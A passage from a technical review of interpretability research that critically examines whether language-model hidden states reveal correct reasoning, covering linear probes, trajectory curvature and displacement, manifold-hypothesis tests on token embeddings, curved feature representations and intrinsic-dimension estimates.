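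Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to test whether such differences can predict errors. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The late-step features are the state just before the answer marker and the change over the last step, compressed to 128 principal components.

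| Information given to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Change during Step 1, average over layers | 0.63 |
| Number of steps | 0.649 |
| Next-token probabilities at step boundaries, best setting | 0.765 |
| Late-step features, best layer | 0.852 |
| Late-step features, lengths balanced | 0.847 |

The best single run reached 0.87, at layer 29. Balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions hardly lowers the score, so the late signal reflects more than the number of steps, though the early signal predicts correctness no better than that number does. When Sun and colleagues used the predictor to decide where to intervene, it flagged 12.3% of the test solutions, or about 162, of which 90 were wrong.

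They describe this as predicting correctness mid-reasoning, but the late-step features include the model's state after it has finished its working and just before it gives the answer. On GSM8K, the last step usually contains the result already, so the predictor is mostly classifying completed solutions.

They also argue that correctness lies in how the model reaches its final state as well as in where that state is. Their repeated runs don't support this. The final state alone, compressed to 128 components, gives an AUC of 0.859, and adding the change over the last step gives 0.853, well within the variation between runs. A linear probe is in any case a poor tool for separating the two ideas. Leaving the compression aside, a probe that receives the last state $h_b$ and the change from an earlier state $h_a$ computes

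$$w_1 \cdot h_b + w_2 \cdot (h_b - h_a) = (w_1 + w_2)\cdot h_b - w_2 \cdot h_a$$

This is just a probe on two locations, and the important result is that the earlier location added nothing to the later one.

The predictor also loses much of its accuracy outside the setting it was trained on. After training on GSM8K, its AUC is 0.73 on the 500 MATH problems, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without formatting instructions. Part of the signal seems tied to format, because the last test uses questions from the same benchmark and changes only the prompt. Probes that identify the step number transfer far better, with best-layer accuracies of at least 0.83 in all three settings. Step number therefore seems to have a much more stable location in activation space than correctness does.

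### Displacement, velocity and curvature

Other studies describe the whole path with quantities from the physics of motion. Suppose a trajectory passes through three points in a plane, $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$. The velocities are the changes from one point to the next, $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. The path is 7 units long, but the net displacement, the straight-line distance from start to end, is 5.

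Curvature measures how sharply the path turns, and the formulas for it differ. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, use Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the three points. Here the radius is 2.5, so the curvature is 0.4. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, use the first velocity $v$ and the acceleration $a$, which is the change in velocity:

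$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2 \lVert a\rVert^2 - (v\cdot a)^2}}{\lVert v\rVert^3}$$

With $v = (3,0)$ and $a = (-3,4)$, this gives $12/27$, or about 0.44.

Both measures depend on step size. If every coordinate doubles, the path keeps its shape but both curvatures halve. The formula from Jiang and colleagues is therefore not scale-invariant, although they describe it that way. A trajectory with longer steps will have a larger displacement and a lower curvature even if it turns in exactly the same way.

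### The same logic on different subjects

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the shape of a path reflects the logic of an argument or its subject. They had GPT-5 write 30 chains of deduction, each with 8 to 16 steps, and rewrite them for 20 topics in four languages, which gave 2,430 texts. They then ran the texts through models from the Qwen and Llama families, averaged the final-layer states within each step to get one point per step, and compared the paths of texts that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. For Qwen3 0.6B, the average similarities were as follows.

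| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Position mostly reflects the language of the text. Texts with the same logic have more similar velocity and curvature, even if their subject and language differ. The pattern is similar in the other five models, including one with 8 billion parameters. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps, the similarity between texts with the same logic fell to 0.02 for both velocity and curvature but hardly changed for position.

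This is good evidence that the path contains structure that position obscures, though a velocity similarity of 0.17 is small in absolute terms. It is less certain that this structure reflects logic. Texts from one template probably also have long and short sentences in the same places and share connectives such as "if" and "therefore". These similarities could make the paths turn at the same points, and shuffling would remove that match too.

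The study also includes no wrong solutions. Zhou and colleagues write that they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's answers because the models only process finished deductions. Their results show that the shape of a path can be independent of the subject. A correctness signal that works across subjects would need this property.

### Does correct reasoning go farther and straighter?

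Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions by sampling ten per question from four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, social situations and fables. They report that correct solutions have high displacement and low curvature, while wrong ones stall and keep changing direction.

Their method, TRACED, starts with the final-layer state at every token. It weights the entries so that a movement counts for more if it changes the scores of possible next tokens, and then keeps only eight directions. To choose these, Jiang and colleagues average the covariance matrices of token-to-token changes over correct solutions to get $C^+$, and over wrong solutions to get $C^-$. The eight directions are the leading eigenvectors of

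$$C^+ - \lambda C^-$$

where $\lambda$ scales the two matrices to the same overall size. In these eight dimensions, they compute the average curvature and the displacement per token, $M = \lVert z_T - z_0\rVert / T$, where $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the first and last states and $T$ is the number of tokens. A simple classifier then predicts correctness from these two numbers.

Predicting correctness from displacement and curvature gives an AUC of 0.62 to 0.87. This is higher than the AUC of a logistic-regression probe in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average advantage over all 24 is 0.03. This is the best evidence that the path matters, because the method uses only two numbers per solution while the probe uses thousands. Displacement contributes more than curvature. For the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the AUC is 0.76 with displacement alone, 0.72 with curvature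 alone and 0.81 with both.

However, some of the comparisons may use very few answers. For Qwen3 4B on the science benchmark GPQA, the AUCs of all seven competing methods are multiples of 0.02. Five right and five wrong answers would produce this pattern, because AUC is the share of the 25 right-wrong pairs that a method ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. TRACED's score of 0.705 is not a multiple of 0.02, so it may come from a different set of answers or from an average over several sets.

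The method also partly builds in its description of correct reasoning. The leading eigenvectors of $C^+ - \lambda C^-$ are the directions in which correct solutions move a lot relative to wrong ones. It is not surprising that correct solutions move more along them, even on new questions, and larger steps also lower the curvature. But the choice of directions doesn't explain the predictive success. Without the projection, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a classifier ranks answers, falls only from 0.828 to 0.813 for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K.

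Length is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues report that net displacement grows roughly as $T^{0.82}$ in correct solutions and $T^{0.53}$ in wrong ones, which they liken to directed motion and a random walk. Because $M$ divides displacement by $T$, it falls with length in both groups. If a wrong solution doubles in length, its $M$ drops by about 28%, so a low $M$ can indicate just a long solution. As a check on difficulty, they split the DeepSeek model's solutions by number of steps, and the AUC stayed between 0.748 and 0.775 for short, medium and long ones. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although solutions with the same number of steps can still differ a lot in tokens.

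The growth rates are hard to reconcile with Anderson's finding that changes between consecutive tokens almost cancel. If the states were nearly independent, the distance between the first and last would hardly depend on $T$. Both results could hold if the eight selected directions drift slowly while most others fluctuate.

### Location or motion

Movement can also mean the change in a token's hidden state from layer to layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) records this change for every token as a model reads a question with one candidate answer. The model doesn't produce a chain of thought, so the method tests whether a supplied answer can be identified as wrong from how the model processes it.

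Among simple measures such as velocity, acceleration and curvature, velocity predicted correctness best. None did so consistently across benchmarks, and the results were even less consistent for Qwen2.5 14B than for Llama 3.1 8B. The next method used a small recurrent network to read the full sequence of changes. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the network averaged 79.3% accuracy on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. Its average was also higher than the probe's for each of the other seven training sets.

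One score in that average looks wrong. The network gets 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when trained on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% when trained on BoolQ itself. The high score seems more likely to come from some regularity in how the candidates were written than from a general ability to detect truth. Without BoolQ, the lead over the probe shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2.

Damirchi and colleagues argue that changes between layers work better than hidden states because they remove fixed information about the words. Their comparison gives mixed support. With hidden states as input instead of changes, the same network had higher average accuracy after training on ARC-Challenge (83.8% against 79.6%) and ARC-Easy (78.1% against 77.8%), but lower accuracy after training on OpenBookQA (71.8% against 78.4%). Restricting the network to changes at the middle layer lowered its accuracy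 on unseen benchmarks to 70.4%, about the same as the probe's. Much of the network's advantage over the probe therefore seems to come from using many layers, whether as hidden states or as changes.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares the location of hidden states with the changes between them more directly, again with supplied answers. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on one hidden state picks the correct candidate for 68.6% of questions, and a network that reads only the changes does so for 62.2%. On benchmarks outside the training set, the network does better than the probe for five of six training sets, by 3 to 13 points, and slightly worse for the sixth. The proposed explanation is that location contains more information about correctness but also more about the wording of the answer, which may mislead a probe on a new benchmark.

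To solve this, the paper gives the network the changes and a limited description of location. One added component records which of 128 learned regions contains the answer's final state. Another records the direction of the states, but not their length, at six middle-to-late layers. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy is 62.2% with the changes alone, 73.8% with the region added, 73.0% with the direction added and 74.7% with both, so location adds up to 12.5 percentage points. Every version includes the changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changes contribute. There is some evidence that they help, because each of the three components, when scored separately, got some questions right that the other two missed.

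Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2% accuracy for their network on ARC-Challenge with Llama 3.1 8B, 20 points more than the later paper reports for the same method, benchmark and model. The gap is unexplained, though the papers may count accuracy differently. A difference of a few points between results from the two papers therefore means little.

On present evidence, changes in hidden states are no better an indicator of correctness than the hidden states themselves. Methods that read changes transfer better than methods that read a single hidden state, but the former use many layers and the latter only one. When both use every layer, neither is consistently better.

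### A few directions predict correctness

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions a predictor needs to distinguish correct from incorrect answers by the location of their hidden states. They studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers supplied. Each point is the hidden state at the last token of an answer.

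They reduced the states with partial least squares, which uses the labels to find the directions that vary most closely with correctness. They then trained a probe on the first direction, the first two, and so on up to 32. In every model, the AUC peaked between two and eight directions and then fell. The table shows four of the models, and its last column gives the AUC of their ordinary probe, which is trained on the whole hidden state with a penalty that keeps its weights small.

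| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.95 |

Cho and colleagues interpret the fall after the peak as a sign that the extra directions contain no useful information, so a probe trained on limited labels fits noise instead. But the last column shows that the probe on the whole state beats the best low-dimensional one by 0.02 to 0.07 in nine of the 11 models, and the two are about equal in the others. Directions beyond the eighth can't be useless if a probe that uses them does better. The fall probably has more to do with how partial least squares uses a few hundred labelled questions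 than with where the information is.

The exact peak also depends on the set-up. In a second sweep of Qwen2 7B, with a fixed layer and a simpler procedure, the best number of directions for TruthfulQA was 12 instead of 5, though the scores for 8 to 16 directions were within noise of each other. The best numbers for three other question sets were 2, 3 and 5.

The more robust finding is that the first direction alone comes within 0.07 of the peak in all 11 models. Cho and colleagues also find that a simple rule works about as well as a trained probe on the same reduced states. The rule classifies a state by whether it is nearer to the average correct state or the average incorrect state. That depends only on the state's position along the line joining the two averages, so the rule uses a single direction even in an eight-dimensional subspace.

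That direction varies with the kind of question. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. They scored below chance on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated and correct answers, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Training on several sets raised the AUC on an unseen one to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the larger models, so some of the signal is shared. Still, a few directions per benchmark could add up to many directions for correctness in general.

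In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) choose their directions by applying singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, without using correctness labels. The decomposition ranks directions in the hidden state by how strongly they can affect next-token scores. They discard roughly the top 95% and keep the rest, which they call the "reasoning subspace". A small neural network, trained with labels, then gives each token a hallucination score, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole answer.

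They tried between 32 and 1,024 directions, and 256 worked best. This is 7% of the entries in a hidden state of Qwen2.5 7B and 6% in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly more than the 5% they quote. The AUC on four sets of factual questions was between 0.84 and 0.93. On one of the sets, using random directions from the same decomposition instead lowered it from 0.84 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.89 to 0.60 for Llama. The directions that barely affect the next token thus contain more information about errors than random ones do.

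There is little basis for calling that information "reasoning", since the questions ask for short factual answers, not worked solutions. The part of the final-layer state that the unembedding matrix discards has no further effect. It is left over from earlier computation, which may or may not be reasoning.

The test set also makes the task easier. Hu and colleagues call a question "known" if at least one of ten generated answers is right. They train on three quarters of the known questions and test on the other quarter plus all the unknown ones. Every right answer in the test therefore comes from a known question, while many wrong ones come from unknown questions. A detector could score well just by recognising unfamiliar questions.

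### Why five readable dimensions do not make a five-dimensional cloud

The number of directions in Cho and colleagues' sweep describes the label, not the cloud, and a calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose correct and incorrect states are equally common and both are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in all 4,096 directions, but their averages differ by a distance $\delta$ along one direction. The best possible AUC is

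$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.93, like that of Llama 3.1 8B in the sweep, requires $\delta \approx 2.09$. The gap between the groups then adds $\delta^2/4$, or about 1.09, to a total variance of 4,096, which is less than 0.03%. The participation ratio of the combined cloud is still about 4,095. A sweep should work best with a single direction, because every further one can only fit noise. It would return a dimension of 1 for a cloud that fills the whole space.

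Cho and colleagues distinguish the dimension of the states from the dimension of the correctness label. At the layers where their probes work best, the Levina–Bickel estimate for the states is 8 to 12, while the dimension for the label is 2 to 8. The estimate for the states has the usual problems of neighbour-based methods. The "manifold" in the title is a flat subspace chosen for its relation to correctness.

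Hidden states also have to represent much more than correctness. In the results above, they contain information about the language of a text, the current step of a solution and something about the form of an argument. A probe may need only a few directions for each of these, but if the directions differ, the cloud of hidden states must extend along all of them.

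## Whether transformer activations lie on manifolds at all

The term "reasoning manifold" implies that hidden states lie on a smooth surface with one fixed dimension. Robinson and colleagues tested this assumption for input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer, and rejected it for all four models they tested. Other researchers have found smooth curves inside language models and shown that the models compute with some of them. Both findings could be right, because each curve represents a single feature, such as a character count, whereas the test covers the whole set of embeddings.

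### Counting tokens in growing balls

The test of Robinson and colleagues uses the same growth law as the neighbour-based estimators. If $N(r)$ is the number of tokens in a small ball of radius $r$ around a chosen token, then on an $n$-dimensional manifold

$$\log N(r) \approx \log K + n \log r$$

where $K$ is a constant. A plot of the log count against the log radius is a straight line, and its slope is the dimension.

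Real data are noisy, so a second null hypothesis allows for some thickness. If points are scattered over a long, thin strip, a ball smaller than the strip's width gains points in two directions as it grows, so the slope is 2. A larger ball gains points only lengthwise, and the slope drops to 1. A smooth space in which every point has the same kind of small-scale spread is called a fibre bundle. On a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it can't rise. A rise suggests something like a thread sticking out of a thicker lump. A small ball around a token on the thread contains only thread, and the count grows faster once the ball reaches the lump.

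For each token, Robinson and colleagues look for changes in slope and compute a p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below 0.001, they reject the manifold hypothesis at that token, whether the slope rises or falls. If it rises, they also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis. They only use radii below an estimate of the reach, which they chose by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. A rejection can therefore mean either a true irregularity, such as a pinch or a change of dimension, or a surface that curves more tightly than this estimate allows.

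The first three columns of numbers in the table come from their results. The last two are simple calculations of how many rejections a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance and how many tokens pass a stricter threshold of 5% divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | Expected by chance | Pass stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 | 2 |
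| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

In total, the tests reject the manifold hypothesis for 195 tokens, compared with about 165 expected by chance. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If all the p-values were corrected this way, the comparison with chance would be wrong and the rejections would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis. But then it would be a strange coincidence that the share of rejected tokens is close to 0.1% in every model.

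Chance alone would produce about 16 tokens with p-values below 0.0001, but there are 48. In principle, a single irregular point is enough to show that a space is not a manifold. Still, the hypothesis is rejected for only seven of 164,543 tokens, which is far from "frequently rejected", the phrase used in the abstract.

Uneven density could also explain some of the rejections. Suppose the tokens lie on a flat plane, with 100 of them within distance 1 of the chosen token, and the ring between distances 1 and 2 is ten times as dense. The count grows from 100 to 3,100 as the radius doubles, so the slope rises from 2 to about 5. The growth law holds at small enough radii whatever the density, but a finite vocabulary may have too few tokens at those radii to detect it.

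Robinson and colleagues report that the rejected tokens in GPT-2 can only begin words, that those in Pythia are nearly all fragments or short meaningless strings, and that the other two models have a mixture. They suggest that words with several meanings cause irregularities, citing "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. The pattern is weaker than they describe, since about a third of the GPT-2 tokens lack the label for word beginnings, and the Pythia list includes "psychotic", "Hebrew", "Austria" and "chairman". A list produced mostly by chance would also contain many word beginnings, fragments and ambiguous words, because they are common in the models' vocabularies.

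They also argue that the local dimension varies too much between tokens. At small radii in Mistral, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 9 or less and a quarter have 220 or more. Random error in the estimates is far too small to explain that range. A histogram of the estimates for GPT-2 has at least three peaks. On a conference poster, Robinson and colleagues label one peak as containing numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, another as single English words, and a third as mostly word fragments.

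This is better evidence than the rejections, though the largest values can't be right. In Llemma all three quartiles are 4,096, the ambient dimension, and 32,016 points are too few to estimate that many dimensions. The count probably jumps because nearly all of a token's neighbours are at almost the same distance, which makes the slope very steep. At larger radii the middle half of the estimates runs only from 8 to 14 in Llemma and from 5 to 9 in Mistral. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) also finds a range of dimensions, using a different measure, and reports that tokens with low values often belong to clusters of related meaning.

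### From input embeddings to later layers

Each vocabulary entry has exactly one input embedding, but in later layers the same token has a different hidden state in every context. Jaca and colleagues find that the embeddings in their model have a different correlation dimension from the hidden-state trajectories, which pass through states that match no vocabulary entry. A test on the embeddings is therefore not direct evidence about the states that a model produces while it reasons.

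Robinson and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. Let $T$ be the set of token embeddings, $d$ the dimension of a manifold that contains it, $\ell$ the length of the vectors and $w$ the number of tokens in the context. Suppose someone collects $m$ output tokens, with

$$w \ge m > \frac{2wd}{\ell}$$

Given enough output tokens, almost every transformer maps the set of all possible contexts into its outputs without merging points or tearing the set, so an irregularity in the input remains in the output. For Mistral, with $d = 48$ and $w = \ell = 4{,}096$, 97 output tokens are enough.

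The theorem has limited relevance to studies of correct reasoning. It concerns $m$ outputs jointly, whereas these studies use hidden states at one layer, often individually or averaged. It also covers all possible contexts, and correct solutions are a tiny part of these. Part of a set can be a manifold even if the whole set isn't. For example, two crossing lines don't form a manifold, but a piece of one line away from the crossing does. Finally, the theorem applies to "almost every" possible transformer, but training selects very particular ones, which could be exceptions.

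A further argument, that longer contexts can't permanently remove irregularities, relies on a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space must be one too. In 1959 R. H. Bing described a space that isn't a manifold even though its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are unusual, and the conclusion still holds for pinches and changes of dimension, so the mistake probably matters little here.

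Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will get less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one, but they leave the experiment to future work. Until someone runs it, we know only that the irregularities exist in the token lookup table, not whether they affect anything the model does later.

### Curves that models compute with

The best evidence for manifolds in later layers concerns single features. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested whether the model uses it. When they deleted the curve's subspace from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average state for 42 with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions of the subspace.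 This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

They also found that an attention head uses the curve to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. In the hidden state, the directions for a count and the matching line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. The head's learned matrices rotate one curve onto the other, so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. As a result, the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This wouldn't work if the count were stored along a straight line, because a linear map can only stretch or shift a single number.

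The bending also lets the model keep 150 counts distinguishable in only six dimensions. Placing them along one direction would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, so the states for neighbouring counts must overlap, and there is no sign of the empty gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays.

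*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a general account of such curves. It defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the years from 1900 to 1999 or the colours around a colour wheel. Its first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in the hidden state, and that this direction changes continuously with the value, so a range of years becomes a curve and the colour wheel becomes a loop. A feature with only seven separate values, such as the day of the week, is represented by seven separate points, so the account doesn't require weekdays to form a continuous ring.

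Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance $\mathsf{d}$ between the values. Write it as $g(\mathsf{d}^2)$, with $g(0) = 1$ and $g$ falling as the distance grows. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for small $\mathsf{d}$

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(\mathsf{d}^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\mathsf{d}^2$$

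where $\phi$ maps each value to its direction. Every small step along the curve is therefore the same multiple, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$, of the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps, lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the feature itself, however much the curve winds.

The evidence that transformer activations lie on manifolds is suggestive but thin. In a layer of GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve do not match the number of years between two dates, because recent years are spread farther apart. After finding this mismatch, Modell and colleagues switched to the logarithm of 2019 (the year of GPT-2's release) minus the year, and got a correlation of 0.99. Their other two examples, colours and calendar dates, come from a model that produces one vector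 for a whole text, not from the hidden states of a model that generates text. They also did no causal tests.

The first causal tests of curved features used the weekday and month circles. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the state for Monday with the point on the circle for another day, setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as guessing would, so a clear shape in the hidden states does not guarantee that the model can use it for a given task.

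The latest disagreement is about the space between the values. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved late-layer states of Llama 3.1 8B from one value to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, along either a fitted curve or a straight line. They measured how far the resulting outputs strayed from the model's ordinary ones, and found that outputs along the curve strayed 2.8 times less on average across weekdays, months, letters and ages. They also searched for hidden states that would make the outputs change in a natural order, and these traced a path closer to the curve than to the straight line. For weekdays, the fit was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for the line, where 1 is perfect.

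This shows that the straight line is a poor route, but not that the states between days are meaningful. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes exactly through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, where one would expect ordinary outputs, so a path that hopped between seven isolated clusters would also score well.

On the same prompts, Gupta and colleagues again found stepwise changes when they steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. They also tested whether the ring encodes the time of day. Pushing a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the state moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed on one day's side. The model represents both time of day and doubt, but not as positions between the days.

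Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be a bad test case because there are only seven of them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a continuous quantity, a model's estimate of the mean of a distribution, for means between 300 and 700. These states also lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line pushed the outputs far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

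### Many pieces of different dimension

A space can be smooth almost everywhere without being a manifold. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a room with a narrow corridor. The room is two-dimensional, the corridor is effectively one-dimensional, and the doorway between them looks like neither. Mathematicians call a space made of smooth pieces joined in this way a stratified space. "Union of manifolds" is a looser term for several manifolds that may or may not touch.

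*The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), which shares two authors with the embedding test, had already argued that tokens lie on a stratified space, which is made of manifold pieces that can differ in dimension. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) extends the idea to the vectors that language models produce for whole inputs, where the pieces might correspond to subjects, meanings or how predictable the text is. Some researchers who rely on smoothness have also weakened their assumptions. For example, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the evidence against a single manifold and assumes only that each small neighbourhood of related meanings is close to a manifold.

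There is also a good theoretical reason to expect pieces of different dimension. Modell and colleagues, building on Engels and colleagues, write a hidden state as a sum over the features present in the text:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the set of features present in $x$, $\rho_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, and $v_f$ is its position on its own manifold. If each feature's position has one coordinate, and the features vary independently in separate subspaces, each feature adds two dimensions, one for position and one for strength. A text with three such features lies on a six-dimensional piece, and a text with ten lies on a 20-dimensional piece. The curves found in single features would therefore combine into pieces of different dimensions, as in the stratified picture.

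The pieces can also differ in shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that, at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, temperatures lie along a line and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface.

There is less direct evidence from inside transformers, and some of it comes from a model that plays a game. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to collect coins while avoiding spotlights, then estimated local dimension from volume growth near each of about 4,500 states from its first block. The local dimensions fell into four clusters between 6 and 21. In the two games they plot, the dimension rose around the time the player collected a coin and when the player had several plausible moves. If something similar happens in a chain of thought, the dimension would change from token to token within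 a single solution.

Curry and colleagues prove that some stratified space fits practically any growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes. Growth curves can therefore be evidence against a manifold but hardly against a stratified space, so a good fit, here or in other studies, is only weak evidence for the stratified view. The measured dimensions also depend on the settings. The highest was 21 when Curry and colleagues fixed the range of neighbour counts, but 45 when they fixed the range of radii.

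By contrast, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families lie on a single manifold of about 15 to 22 dimensions with low curvature. But a dimension estimator returns a number for any point cloud, even one made of many pieces, so a stable average is weak evidence that every piece has that dimension.

Suppose half the states lie on pieces of dimension 5 and half on pieces of dimension 50, and every local estimate is perfect. Averaging the local estimates gives 27.5. TwoNN averages the logarithms of the distance ratios instead, which are 1/5 and 1/50 on average, so it gives

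$$\hat d = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{-1} \approx 9.1$$

No state has a local dimension near either number. The result also depends on the mixture. TwoNN gives 6.8 if 70% of the states are on the five-dimensional pieces and 13.5 if 30% are. Correct solutions could therefore appear to have half the dimension of incorrect ones just because, for example, they contain more digits and equals signs, even if both use the same pieces.

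### From one feature to correct reasoning

The work on single features makes a manifold for correct reasoning a little more plausible, because it shows that training can produce smooth, curved, low-dimensional structures in a transformer and that the model's behaviour can depend on them. It also sets a high standard of evidence. Gurnee and colleagues knew in advance that the coordinate was the character count, arranged the states by it, and changed the model's output predictably by moving along the curve.

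An answer is usually either right or wrong, so correctness is not a coordinate of this kind. A manifold of correct reasoning would need coordinates that distinguish one correct solution from another. Li and colleagues estimate the number of these coordinates but don't identify any. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach gets difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with numbers, and correct reasoning is surely one of those.

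The feature curves also come from averages, which cancel nearly everything else the states represent. Individual states are much more scattered. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that states for the same weekday scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. The scatter fell to 0.23 after they removed the shift that the preceding words cause in all seven days alike, so most of it came from those words, even within the two dimensions that show the weekdays best. A full hidden state has thousands of other dimensions that can vary with the text, so we can infer almost nothing about the dimension of the full set of states from a one-dimensional curve for one feature.

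Evidence against a single manifold does little to weaken the claim that correct answers occupy their own region. REMA measures the distance from an answer to nearby correct ones, which makes sense whether the points lie on a smooth surface, on many separate pieces or on no such structure. However, a single dimension for "correct reasoning" becomes hard to interpret. Comparing states of the same kind, such as those at the equals signs in right and wrong solutions to the same problem, would be more informative, because a difference in the mixture of pieces is then less likely to be mistaken for a difference in dimension.

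## Whether intrinsic-dimension estimates measure dimension

Intrinsic-dimension estimates usually rise over a language model's early layers, peak and then fall. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this shape is evidence against the estimators, because a layer cannot turn a low-dimensional set into a higher-dimensional one. If they are right, the estimators have a problem beyond their known bias in high dimensions, and it affects every neighbour-based estimate for reasoning, including those of Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. Their theorem is correct, but it does not apply to most measurements on language models. Their account of what the estimates reflect instead of dimension is more convincing.

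### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues reported the pattern in image classifiers in 2019. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak, then a valley and sometimes a second peak in transformers trained on images and proteins, and did a preliminary analysis of one language model. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied ordinary text in five language models, each with about seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They ran Gride on the last-token hidden states of 10,000 sequences at a time, each 20 tokens long and taken from novels, Wikipedia or a mixed collection of documents. The estimates were on the order of 10. The main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 in four models, but lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23 in OPT, an older model from Meta.

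The peak in estimated dimension depends on training and on coherent text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the estimates stayed low in every layer. They also found no peak in untrained models.

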